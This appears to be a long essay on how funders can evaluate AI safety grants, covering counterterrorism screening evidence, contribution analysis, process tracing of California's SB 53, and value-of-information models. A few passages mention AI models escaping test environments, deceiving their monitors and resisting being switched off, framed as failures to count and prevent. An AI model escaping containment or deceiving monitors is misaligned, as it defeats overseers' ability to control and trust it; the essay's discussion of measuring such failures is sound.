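Several of these looked at the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. On average, screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings per period, usually three months, but also with 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and hostage-taking. When Lum and colleagues combined all the findings on screening, the net effect was a fall of about one event, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0. They warn that these averages mix overlapping data and different lengths of time, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. The likely explanation is that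 some terrorists switched to easier targets, so an evaluator who counted only hijackings would have overstated the success of screening.

Other measures did no better. Fortifying embassies and protecting diplomats had no clear effect, and attacks increased in the short run after military retaliation.

The evidence has improved slowly since then. *Criminal justice interventions for preventing radicalisation, violent extremism and terrorism* (Sydes, Hine and colleagues, 2023) screened 63,763 records on police, courts and prisons and found 70 studies good enough to include, 16 of them randomised trials. Only 14 measured terrorist incidents, and just one measured whether effects had spread or attacks had moved elsewhere, the problem found with metal detectors. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme* (Neyroud, Aziz and Kubicek, 2024) describes a review of police efforts to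 build ties with communities. The review found one usable study among 2,273 candidates, and that study relied on survey responses.

Fewer small attacks also don't necessarily mean a lower risk of a very large one. The seven studies found by Lum and colleagues used data from 1961 to 2000. In 2001, terrorists who had passed through airport screening hijacked four planes and killed nearly 3,000 people.

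### Which of these methods could work for AI

An ozone-style estimate needs a model that has already predicted smaller effects of the same process. Nobody has such a model for AI. An evaluator would also have to guess what AI companies would have done without safety work, which is at least as hard as guessing future CFC sales.

Comparing countries or companies won't work for extinction because everyone would die, however careful their own country or company had been. Evaluators could instead compare local harms, for instance by checking whether companies with stricter security have fewer models stolen. But safety methods spread between companies, as software patches did, so this comparison would understate how much the careful companies' work helps. Comparing preparedness scores has the same problem.

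A funder can count hazards if people agree on what is hazardous. For AI, it could count the copies of powerful models that thieves could easily steal, or the models running without a particular safeguard. But experts disagree about which AI models, if any, could threaten humanity, whereas tests have shown how destructive a warhead is. Models are also much easier to copy than warheads, so deleting one copy may remove no danger.

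AI produces frequent smaller failures, which is the condition it comes closest to meeting. If companies published how many times their models escaped from test environments, evaluators could check whether that number changed after a new safeguard. Companies should also count other kinds of misbehaviour, in case a model that can no longer escape starts deceiving its monitors instead. But given the airport studies, evaluators should not treat a fall in these failures as a fall in the risk of the largest one.

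Nobody appears to have used any of these methods to publish an estimate of how much past AI safety work has reduced extinction risk. In a forum thread, *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, someone asked which research had reduced the risk. One respondent suggested asking which techniques companies would use today if AI suddenly advanced much faster than expected. This helps show whether research is ready for use, though a technique can be ready and still fail. There may also be little to credit so far, since AI has probably not yet been capable of causing extinction, and any disaster that today's work averts would come later.

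The published calculations are forecasts based on guesses. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* asks readers for the total risk from AI and the share of it that doubling the safety effort would remove. Answers of 10% and 5% give a reduction of half a percentage point. One commenter found the numbers quite hard to estimate. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* assumes that researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where safety work matters, and divides that chance among them.

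A commenter objected that an extra researcher adds less than the average one. If 500 researchers had an 8% chance of averting disaster and 1,000 had a 10% chance, the 1,000 would average 100 microdooms each, but the second 500 would have added only 40 each. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk*, Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. A funder can use that figure to value a reduction in risk, but not to determine whether a grant achieved one.

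Funders could at least make sure someone keeps the evidence needed to judge a safeguard, which nobody did for the computer repairs. Before a company installs a safeguard, a funder could pay an independent team to run the unprotected model in a sealed simulation and publish the results for a random sample of tasks. The team would also record how many serious failures it expects in real use, with and without the safeguard. If few failures then occur, people could check whether the unprotected model had often failed.

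## Can a policy change be traced to those who pushed for it?

A new law leaves more evidence than a disaster that never happened. It has a date, a series of drafts and people who remember arguing over them. Suppose the legislature has passed the law on outside safety tests, and the think tank tells its funder that its work got the testing clause included. An evaluator can't rerun the vote without the think tank, but she can look for signs that the group changed the law, even if she knows nothing about the risk of extinction.

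### One law with many causes

She first has to decide what the claim means. The obvious test, whether the clause would be missing without the think tank, gives odd results when several groups push for the same thing.

Suppose a bill needs 41 votes in a chamber of 80 and gets 45, including three from members won over by one group and three from members won over by another. If only one of the groups had been absent, the bill would still have passed with 42 votes, so neither group made a difference if the test is whether the bill would have failed without it. Yet without both groups, the bill would have failed with 39. Now suppose the bill gets exactly 41 votes, and five groups each won over one member. Each group can truthfully say the bill would have failed without it, so a funder who paid all five and added up their results would count one law five times.

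Funders can make the shares add up to one law by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages what each group adds when it joins the campaign, across every order in which the groups could have joined. The first two groups get half the credit each, and the five groups get a fifth each. This divides praise fairly, but a funder deciding whether to pay one of the groups again still needs to know what would happen without it.

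John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, preferred to ask whether a programme was a contributory cause. MandE News' *Making causal claims* describes this as a necessary part of a package of causes that together were enough to produce the result. The testing clause may have needed the think tank's draft, a willing legislator and a recent scandal, none of which would have produced it alone.

### Contribution analysis

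Mayne developed contribution analysis to test claims of this kind. Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, recommends it when an experiment isn't practical. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* sets out his six steps, which would look like this for the testing law:

1. State the causal question. The evaluator asks whether it is reasonable to conclude that the think tank made an important contribution to the testing clause, and how confident the funder needs to be. If the grant was plainly too small to matter beside everything else going on, she can stop here.
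2. Set out the theory of change and its rivals. The think tank's staff draft a clause, the bill's author adopts it and the committee keeps it. Alternatively, the author might have copied the clause from a European law, or an AI company might have asked for it.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists, such as drafts, emails and records of hearings.
4. Write the contribution story, an account of how the clause got into the law, and mark the weak links. Emails might show that the author received the draft, while nothing explains why the committee kept it.
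5. Look for evidence that would weaken the story. The evaluator could interview committee staff, a competing group and a lobbyist who opposed the bill.
6. Revise the story. If the lobbyist produces an older draft that already has the clause, the evaluator has to go back and change the theory.

BetterEvaluation also describes a completed evaluation that used the method, on forestry research in the six countries of the Congo Basin. Two research centres, CIFOR and CIRAD, wanted to know whether their work had made forest management more sustainable. The evaluators interviewed people involved and drew up five paths by which research could plausibly have had an effect. They also took into account international campaign groups that were pushing for the same changes. They then tested the paths with 65 interviews, 130 documents and three case studies, including one on Cameroon.

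They found that the centres had contributed most through the national standards that determine how forest regulations work in practice and the criteria that timber companies must meet to get certified. Several researchers reviewed the first case study, and a separate reviewer checked the evidence behind the main findings.

A funder could use this result, because it suggests paying for research that feeds into standards. But the method can't measure the size of the effect, and BetterEvaluation advises against using it for that. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* warns that people now apply the method in such varied ways that it is unclear which claims it can support. The six steps also don't specify how much a given email or interview should change an evaluator's mind, so an evaluator who likes the think tank could follow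 them all and still produce a flattering account.

### Process tracing

Process tracing compares rival explanations of a single event. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator estimates how likely she would be to find it if an explanation were true and if it were false. She divides the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, she then multiplies her prior odds that the explanation is true by this ratio to get her updated odds.

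In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test. These examples start from a 30% chance that a group's work was decisive, meaning that a clause would not be in the law without it. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the group was decisive, and if it wasn't | 30% becomes, if found | 30% becomes, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
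| Straw in the wind | The group met the bill's author | 60%, 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | The group contacted the author before the clause appeared | 95%, 50% | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | An email from the author's staff credits the group with changing the author's mind | 30%, 2% | 87% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive | The author kept full notes on every clause, and they credit the group | 95%, 2% | 95% | 2% |

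Failing a hoop test nearly rules out an explanation, but passing one is only weak evidence for it, since many groups contact authors early. Finding the email would be a smoking gun, which is strong evidence, but not finding it would mean little because people rarely write such emails. Even a smoking gun doesn't exclude other explanations, according to a 2014 article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*. BetterEvaluation notes that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence.

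Evaluators can combine several pieces of evidence. Suppose the evaluator again starts with a 30% probability that the think tank was decisive, which is odds of 3 to 7, and then finds the think tank's draft wording in the law. She thinks there was a 60% chance of this if the think tank was decisive and a 5% chance if it wasn't, so she multiplies her odds by 12. This gives odds of 36 to 7, or a probability of about 84%.

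She then asks the legislative staff, who don't recall the think tank. She puts the chance of this at 20% if it was decisive and 60% if it wasn't, a ratio of one third. The full calculation is

3/7 × 12 × 1/3 = 12/7

which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. The think tank's claim is now more likely than not, but it is far from proven.

This estimate depends on the two ratios. Advocacy groups often share drafts, so the author may have received the same wording from five sources. If the evaluator learned this and cut the first ratio from 12 to 1.5, her final estimate would be 18%. An author may also borrow a group's wording for a clause she had already decided to include. The wording would then be good evidence of who drafted the clause but poor evidence that the law would have lacked it without the group.

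The staff's failure to remember is also open to interpretation. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* gives the example of feeling for change in your pocket. Finding none is strong evidence that there isn't any, because you would have felt it. The staff's failure to remember is weaker evidence, because staff change jobs and a coalition partner may have handed them the draft without mentioning who wrote it. If the evaluator thinks such an explanation is fairly likely and raises the second ratio from one third to two thirds, her final probability is 77%.

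She has to make such guesses, but she can write them down so that others can challenge them. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, reanalysed Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, replacing the four named tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. This makes it harder to call something a smoking gun just because it supports the preferred explanation. TASO also recommends that the more an evaluator changes an explanation to fit conflicting evidence, the more she should look for new evidence that could contradict it.

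BetterEvaluation describes how evaluators combined process tracing with Bayesian updating to test claims about the influence of research in Uganda by IIED, an environment and development institute. In *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, IIED says that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. An evaluator who ends at 63% thinks there is a 63% chance that the think tank was decisive, not that it deserves 63% of the credit.

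### Starting from the change

Both methods begin with a programme's own account of what it did, so they can miss effects that nobody planned. In outcome harvesting, the evaluator instead starts with changes that have happened, such as a new regulation or a minister's change of position, and works backwards to see whether the programme contributed. She asks people outside the programme to confirm the most important changes. This suits campaigns whose plans change every month, though it tends to favour changes that are easy to notice and may miss others, such as a bad bill that failed without publicity.

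Evaluators use bellwether interviews for campaigns that haven't changed any policy yet. They interview influential people, at least half of whom have no special connection with the issue, and tell them only that the conversation will be about policy in general. If several legislators bring up AI testing without prompting, the issue has probably reached the political agenda. Evaluators can repeat the interviews two years later to see whether the answers have changed, but they can't tell from the interviews which campaign caused a change, or whether a new AI model did.

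Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, describe a scorecard for tracking individual politicians. A politician earns one point for attending an event on the issue, three for giving a speech about it at an event, and five for lobbying other policymakers. A rising score can show that a politician is becoming a champion for the issue, but it would also rise if someone other than the advocates being evaluated had persuaded the politician.

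Evaluators disagree about how hard this is. Jackson (2014), in *Evaluation of public policy advocacy*, argues that advocacy is no harder to evaluate than other development work. The evidence comes from a Tanzanian programme that supported business associations. Over five years, evaluators used interviews and business surveys to compare the associations' skill at lobbying. That is encouraging for a funder with many similar grantees, but in AI policy a handful of groups often work together on one important bill, with few other bills to compare it with.

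### Who was responsible for California's AI law?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a good test case for these methods because much of its history is public. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener got a tougher bill, SB 1047, through both houses. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety protocols, report incidents, protect whistleblowers, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to advise him on AI policy. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and Newsom signed it that September.

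Several people and organisations could claim some credit for the law. Newsom said in his announcement that it built on the report he had commissioned. Wiener also credited the report when he expanded the bill in July 2025. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security California Action and Secure AI Project, were the bill's official sponsors, which in California means that they backed it and worked with its author. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September and said that it formalised practices leading AI companies already followed.

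The dates help to test the claim that the expert group supplied the law's content. Wiener's bill already protected whistleblowers at the end of February 2025, before the experts published their first draft in March. That clause can't have come from the report, so the claim fails a hoop test for this part of the law. The experts probably didn't originate the ideas behind the rules on publishing safety policies and reporting incidents either. Wiener added those rules about three weeks after the final report, which fits the claim, but SB 1047 had contained similar rules a year earlier.

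The report may still have made the law possible. Newsom vetoed a bill that came before the report and signed one, SB 53, that came after it, as we would expect if the report had reassured him. But SB 53 was also a weaker bill, with no annual audits or shutdown requirement, and he might have signed it without any report. We can't tell from the veto and the signature alone how much each difference mattered.

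The idea that companies were already doing most of this is also partly supported. Several had published safety policies before the law, which would have made the rules on such policies easy to accept. But this doesn't explain why the law needed whistleblower protections or fines, and it gives little indication of what companies would have kept doing voluntarily under commercial pressure.

The sponsors pass the hoop test, because a decisive group would almost certainly have been involved in the bill, and they were. Two of them had also sponsored SB 1047, so they were working on these ideas long before the experts. But Wiener had already fought for a similar law and had strong reasons to try again, whoever sponsored it. The best evidence would be dated drafts and correspondence showing that a sponsor proposed a clause or talked Wiener out of dropping one. California's open-records law for the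 legislature exempts preliminary drafts and members' correspondence, so an outside evaluator would need the people involved to share them.

These explanations can all be partly true, since rival explanations don't always exclude one another, as Collier (2011) points out in a 2019 addendum to a guide to process tracing. The sponsors and Wiener may have kept the ideas under discussion, the report may have given Newsom a reason to return to them, and the companies' existing policies may have reduced the opposition. It is reasonable to conclude from the public record that the sponsors contributed, but whether any one of them was decisive remains open. A funder who had supported one sponsor should therefore be wary of a claim that the sponsor "passed SB 53".

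Opponents shaped the law too. The second bill left out the first bill's audits, although the experts had written favorably about outside assessment in their report. An evaluator who looks only at what the sponsors gained would miss such losses.

### What donors hear

Donors rarely see an analysis like this, which may be one reason why 13 of the 22 donors in the 2026 Future Matters survey couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All 22 earn to give, meaning that they take well-paid jobs in order to donate. Those at leading AI companies were no better able to tell than the rest. The sample is small, so even if Future Matters had chosen the donors at random, the true share who can't tell could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

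The survey is about what donors know, so it doesn't show that the work fails. Future Matters also has a stake in the field, because the charity Founders Pledge gave it $301,600 for a project that coordinates AI governance groups. Future Matters says donors are confused because it is hard to see what policy work achieves. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, puts more of the blame on donors, who could agree on indicators beforehand but mostly don't. He also says that groups often tell him their work can't be tracked, and that he has never found this to be true.

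Groups have a reason to exaggerate their influence in private reports to donors. They compete for money, the donor didn't see the negotiations, and nobody who did will read the report. If five groups each tell a different donor that they were 60% responsible for the same clause, their claims add up to 300%, and no donor will notice. Some of this exaggeration is probably sincere, because staff remember their own meetings with a senator and often don't know about other groups' meetings.

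The same groups often say very little in public. Future Matters notes that claiming credit openly can ruin a group's most important relationships. A legislator who has spent a year on a bill won't like reading that a think tank wrote it, and opponents would gladly repeat the story. Coalition members have another reason to stay quiet. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen warn that if one member gets the credit for a victory, everybody will claim it, and the coalition may fall apart. Their example is California's Strategic Alliance, 14 groups working on healthy eating and exercise. Its members pursued some policies separately, but in 2005 they jointly promoted a ten-point plan against childhood obesity. The Alliance's name made them more credible, and no member could claim the results as its own.

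Devlin-Foltz and Fagen therefore advise funders to ask for evidence that a grantee contributed to a change, rather than insist on proof that it caused the change. This is good advice for protecting coalitions, but it also benefits groups that did very little, because almost anyone who attended the meetings can show some contribution. A funder choosing between two members of a coalition needs to know more than whether each one contributed.

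Several funders could jointly hire one evaluator to interview every group in the coalition, legislative staff and opponents, with a promise to keep the details confidential. The evaluator could ask each group which of the others mattered most. If one group claims credit for the clause but the other four all name somebody else, it has probably overstated its role. An evaluation with 65 interviews would be far too expensive for a single $500,000 grant, but it could be worthwhile for a law that several funders have spent millions on.

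Exaggeration can also hurt the groups themselves. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people donate over many years, and a donor who discovers one dishonest claim may give less or nothing the next time. Other donors then have to work harder to check claims, including those of honest groups. The risk of losing donations deters exaggeration only if donors are likely to find out, which they aren't while the claims stay private.

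### Credit for a law that may not help

Suppose the funder hires the evaluator and accepts her figure of 63%. She still doesn't know whether the testing law makes a catastrophe less likely. In the earlier example, where she was 60% confident that the law would help, it was worth 100 microdooms on average. The think tank's expected contribution is then

0.63 × 100 = 63 microdooms

If the staff had remembered the think tank well enough to keep her at 84%, the expected contribution would be 84. If she instead became 70% confident that the law helps, it would be 0.63 × 200 = 126. If she had no idea whether the law helps or harms, it would be zero, however certain she was about who deserved the credit. And if the law turned out to be harmful, stronger evidence that the think tank was behind it would count against the think tank.

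California's SB 53 shows how hard it is to determine a law's effect. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. If New York would otherwise have done nothing, SB 53's sponsors could be credited with helping to spread safety rules to a second state, but if New York would otherwise have kept its stricter version, they could be blamed for weakening it. An evaluator with access to the governor's staff might find out which is closer to the truth, but she couldn't learn from emails or interviews whether the stricter version would have made anyone safer.

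## Does trying new approaches pay when results stay hidden?

A funder who doesn't know which approach lowers the risk could pay for several and see which does best. This is sensible in most fields, because a trial costs money once and improves every later choice.

Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, gives an example with drugs that cost $100 per patient. The established drugs extend life by five years on average. A new one extends it by either two years or ten, with even odds, so it averages six and a doctor should already prefer it. A $5,000 trial would show which figure is right. If the answer is ten, she keeps prescribing the new drug, and if it is two, she goes back to the old ones. Her patients then gain

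0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 years

on average, which is 1.5 more than without the trial. The same $5,000 would have bought the new drug for 50 patients and given them 300 years in total, so the trial pays once it guides the treatment of more than 300 / 1.5 = 200 people. (Askell says 2,000, but that doesn't follow from these figures.)

In *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information*, Askell (2019) concludes that if two interventions look equally good, a funder should prefer the one with less evidence behind it, because there is more to learn from it. But this learning depends on seeing results, as a doctor does when she sees how long her patients live.

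### Two approaches to the same risk

Suppose a funder can spend her budget on two approaches to AI safety. Spending it all on the better one would cut the risk of extinction by 0.10 percentage points, and spending it all on the other would cut it by 0.02. She doesn't know which is better. If she picks one at random, she will cut the risk by 0.06 points on average.

Now suppose she can first run a trial that points to the better approach with probability q. If she follows it, the average cut is

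0.10q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.08q

A perfect trial would give her 0.10. At q = 0.5 she gets 0.06, so the trial is no more useful than a coin toss.

The trial also costs money. If it uses a fifth of the budget, and the benefit is proportional to what she spends on the approach she picks, the trial pays only if

0.8 × (0.02 + 0.08q) > 0.06

which means that q must exceed about 0.69. A trial that is right 60% of the time would leave her with a cut of 0.054 points, which is worse than choosing blindly.

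The threshold is this high because the trial itself does not lower the risk. If she instead split that fifth equally between small versions of both approaches, that money would do as much good as a blind choice, and the trial would be worthwhile for any q above 0.5. A pilot can therefore be much better than a separate study, provided it is equally good at showing which approach to choose.

Her main difficulty is that she can't find out what q is, because nobody has a record of how often the approach that won an AI safety trial was also the one that did more to prevent extinction. If she thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, it averages 0.7 and the trial is barely worth running. If the lower figure is 0.3, because the trial might favour the worse approach (as heartbeat counts favoured the harmful heart drugs), the average is 0.6 and she should skip the trial.

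More trials help only if their errors are independent. If three independent trials are each right 70% of the time, their majority result is right 78% of the time. If all three instead rely on the same misleading test score, they are no better than one trial.

### Learning from signals alone

Computer scientists call this kind of problem partial monitoring. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a repeated game. In each round, a learner chooses an action and the world produces an outcome. Together these determine a signal that she sees and a loss that she never sees. She knows in advance two tables that give the loss and the signal for every combination of action and outcome. Her regret is her total loss minus what she would have lost by taking the best single action in every round.

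Bartók and colleagues show that when the outcomes come from a fixed random process, every game with a limited number of actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes. The last column ignores constants that depend on the game:

| Class | What the signals show | Worst-case regret after T rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens, so she needs no signals | 0 | 0 |
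| Easy | Actions worth considering reveal how they compare with close rivals | √T | 32 |
| Hard | She must sometimes take a worse action just to see its signal | T^(2/3) | 100 |
| Hopeless | No action's signal reveals which of the candidates is best | T | 1,000 |

Regret per round shrinks towards zero in easy and hard games, so the learner eventually does about as well as if she had known the best action from the start. It may never shrink in a hopeless game.

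*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) illustrates the difference with a spam filter. The filter can label an email without finding out whether the label was right, or it can accept a loss to check the answer. If that loss is less than half the loss from a mistake, checking is sometimes the best choice even ignoring the value of the information, and the filter learns quickly. If it is higher, labeling at random loses less on average than checking, so the filter sacrifices something every time it checks and learns more slowly. Without the option to check, the game is hopeless because the filter never finds out which labels were right.

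Setting prices is a hard game. A shop sees whether each customer buys, but not the most that the customer would have paid. It can still find the best price, though it may have to try some bad ones first.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains that a game is hopeless when at least two actions could each be the best and the learner can't tell which one is. This can happen even when the learner sees a lot. In an example from Bartók and colleagues with six possible outcomes, the first action has a loss of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the outcome, and the second has a loss of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes, but the fifth and sixth give the same signal.

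Suppose she sees the first outcome 45% of the time and the ambiguous signal 55% of the time. These are the average costs:

| What the ambiguous signal hides | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fifth outcome | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 5 = 3.20 | 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 2 = 3.80 |
| Always the sixth outcome | 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 6 = 3.75 | 0.45 × 6 + 0.55 × 1 = 3.25 |

Each action is better in one of the two cases, and the player could continue indefinitely without learning which case she is in. A funder may be in the same position, because the papers, laws and minor accidents she can see may look the same whichever of the two approaches would do more to prevent extinction.

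*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fallback for computer programs that learn by trial and error. The program tries to see the result of every action and assumes the worst about any result that never appears. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the program can never see what it got from the third, so it takes the gold. Every grant's effect on extinction is hidden, so a funder who followed this rule would refuse them all. But the effect of refusing is hidden too, so she has no option that she can see is good, as the program does with the gold.

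*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a program that can see its rewards only if it presses a button, which reduces its total reward. Once it knows the best route, it should stop pressing the button, because it gets the rewards whether or not it sees them. Funders could treat evaluation the same way, paying for it while it might still change their choices and stopping when it can't. This would work for questions such as whether a training programme brings new people into the field, but funders can't pay to observe a grant's effect on extinction.

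### How grantmaking differs from the games

A real funder is worse off than the learner in these games because she doesn't have the two tables. The shop knows how to interpret a sale at a given price, but a funder who sees a grantee publish ten papers doesn't know how likely that was if the approach works or if it doesn't. She also gets few rounds. She may make only a handful of very large decisions before AI changes so much that the old lessons no longer apply, and after a catastrophe there would be no more rounds.

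She is better off in other ways. "Hopeless" describes the worst case for someone who has only the signals, but a funder can also use arguments and evidence from other fields, which may favour the right approach. She can also create new signals, for example by paying researchers to find better ways to detect deception in AI models.

A funder can also compare grants that share a goal, such as two monitors for the same kind of misbehaviour. But Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, says that choosing between broad categories of work matters more than choosing within them, because a typical project in a great category is far more than ten times as good as one in a mediocre category. If that is right, funders get their best evidence about which projects to choose within a category, which is the less important choice.

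### Reasons for variety that don't depend on outcomes

A funder who never finds out which approach works may still want to support several. One reason is that her theory of how AI could cause a catastrophe might be wrong. With the two approaches above, splitting the budget equally gives 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 points, the same as the average from choosing one at random. The split keeps her from putting everything on the worse approach, but humanity's chance of survival is the same either way.

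Hedging raises that chance if returns diminish. Suppose half the budget achieves 71% of what the whole budget would, because the first dollars pay for the best projects. The split then gives 0.071 + 0.014 = 0.085 points. But some projects need a minimum size. A commenter on *We can do better than argmax* imagines two good plans for a nuclear bomb and only enough uranium for one, so splitting the uranium guarantees that both fail.

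The post itself argues that a community should give most of its resources to the option it considers best and smaller shares to the others. It uses a formula called softmax, in which an option with estimated value v gets a share proportional to

e^(v/τ)

where τ, the "temperature", is higher when people are less sure of their estimates. If a funder rates three approaches at 3, 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the money. A temperature of 0.5 gives 87%, 12% and 2%. This protects her against a common error, since the option that looks best is often the one she has overestimated most. Normally she would lower the temperature as results came in, until nearly all the money went to the best approach. Without outcomes she has much less reason ever to lower it, so she could go on funding the weaker approaches indefinitely.

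Trying different approaches also builds skills. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, work that prepares for powerful AI arriving soon also builds a research community, which can move to other problems if AI takes longer. That community is valuable even if its first project achieves nothing. But people become good at what they practise, and a researcher who has spent five years on a mistaken approach may be slow to leave it.

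Finally, a funder can learn which approaches are feasible. Suppose each of the two approaches has a 50% chance of being impossible to carry out, independently of the other and of which one is better. If she chooses blindly now, she cuts the risk by only 0.03 points on average. If a trial first shows which approaches are feasible, she will have at least one to fund 75% of the time, for an average cut of 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.045 points. Even if the trial uses a fifth of the budget, the average cut is 0.036 points, so the trial is worthwhile although it doesn't show which approach lowers the risk more.

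This is the best of the three reasons, but it assumes that both approaches help. If she has no idea whether an approach would lower or raise the risk, learning that it can be done is worth nothing.

### When lessons arrive too late

Askell's case for exploring applies only when delay does little harm, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. For example, someone shouldn't stop to gather information while a car is driving towards them.

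Suppose the funder plans to spend her budget evenly over the years before powerful AI arrives, and a trial takes all of the first year's money. These are the values of q at which it pays:

| Years left | Budget left after the trial | Trial pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 50% | Never |

With two years left, even a perfect trial gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 points, less than she gets by choosing blindly today.

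Marketers face a milder version of this problem. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) calculate how many customers a company should test two adverts on before sending the better one to everyone else. The best test size grows roughly with the square root of the number of customers. If customers' responses vary ten times as much as the company expects the adverts' average results to vary, it should test each advert on about 430 people when it has 10,000 customers, but on only 100 when it has 1,000. A funder with less time left should likewise run smaller trials, and will have to accept that their results will be wrong more often.

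A short deadline also gives funders a reason to spend faster, which leaves them less money to allocate using what they learn. In a simple model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, funders spend 5% of their money a year if they expect powerful AI in about a decade, and nothing for the first 50 years if they expect it in about a century. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were then spending at most 3%. If a lesson takes three years to learn, a funder who spends 5% a year still has 86% of her capital to use it on, and one who spends 35% a year has 27%, ignoring investment returns.

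New money could make early lessons more valuable. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year, depending on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because a $10 million trial that guides $1 billion of later grants uses only 1% of the total and is worth running if q exceeds about 0.51.

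But the money might not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on a draft quoted Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If AI progress stalled and the companies' value collapsed, funders would have more time to learn but much less money to act on what they learned.

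### Has learning changed later grants?

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists "information value" among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*. Its main example is Robert Miles, whose videos about AI alignment its team first funded through the Long-Term Future Fund. Other funders doubted that technical communication to the public was worthwhile, and the team wanted to find out whether it could be. They came to regard the grant as one of their best and kept funding him. The trial clearly led to more grants, but the lesson was about feasibility, since the team learned that such videos can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

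Coefficient Giving describes its whole AI programme as a process of learning. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that it tests different theories of change and adapts its strategy to what it learns. It deliberately funds people who disagree with one another. It supported one group that found AI could help untrained people develop new pathogens and another that found AI didn't substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute that strongly challenged its views.

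In its early years, Coefficient Giving mostly paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and it now also pays for tests of dangerous capabilities and for technical and policy safeguards. Berger and Oehlsen attribute this change mostly to events that would have happened without its grants, such as rapid progress in AI and growing competition between governments. One of their reasons is closer to learning from grants, because researchers have now observed AI models misbehaving in ways that people had long predicted, and Coefficient Giving funded some research of this kind. Berger and Oehlsen don't describe a case in which it funded two approaches, compared the results and moved money from one to the other.

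Individual grantmakers may also learn little from their own grants. Linch learned mostly by consulting senior grantmakers and thinking the problems through, and recommends careful reviews of past grants as another way for grantmakers to judge their own skill. Public reviews are rare. *Review of past grants* notes that EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, publishes its payouts but few reports on their results. In July 2022 it approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to make and market a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. The funder may know more, but other funders considering a game learned nothing from this grant.

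Funders sometimes commit far larger sums on thin evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 such programmes, reports that the organisation Kairos raised $50 million based on what Kairos called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.
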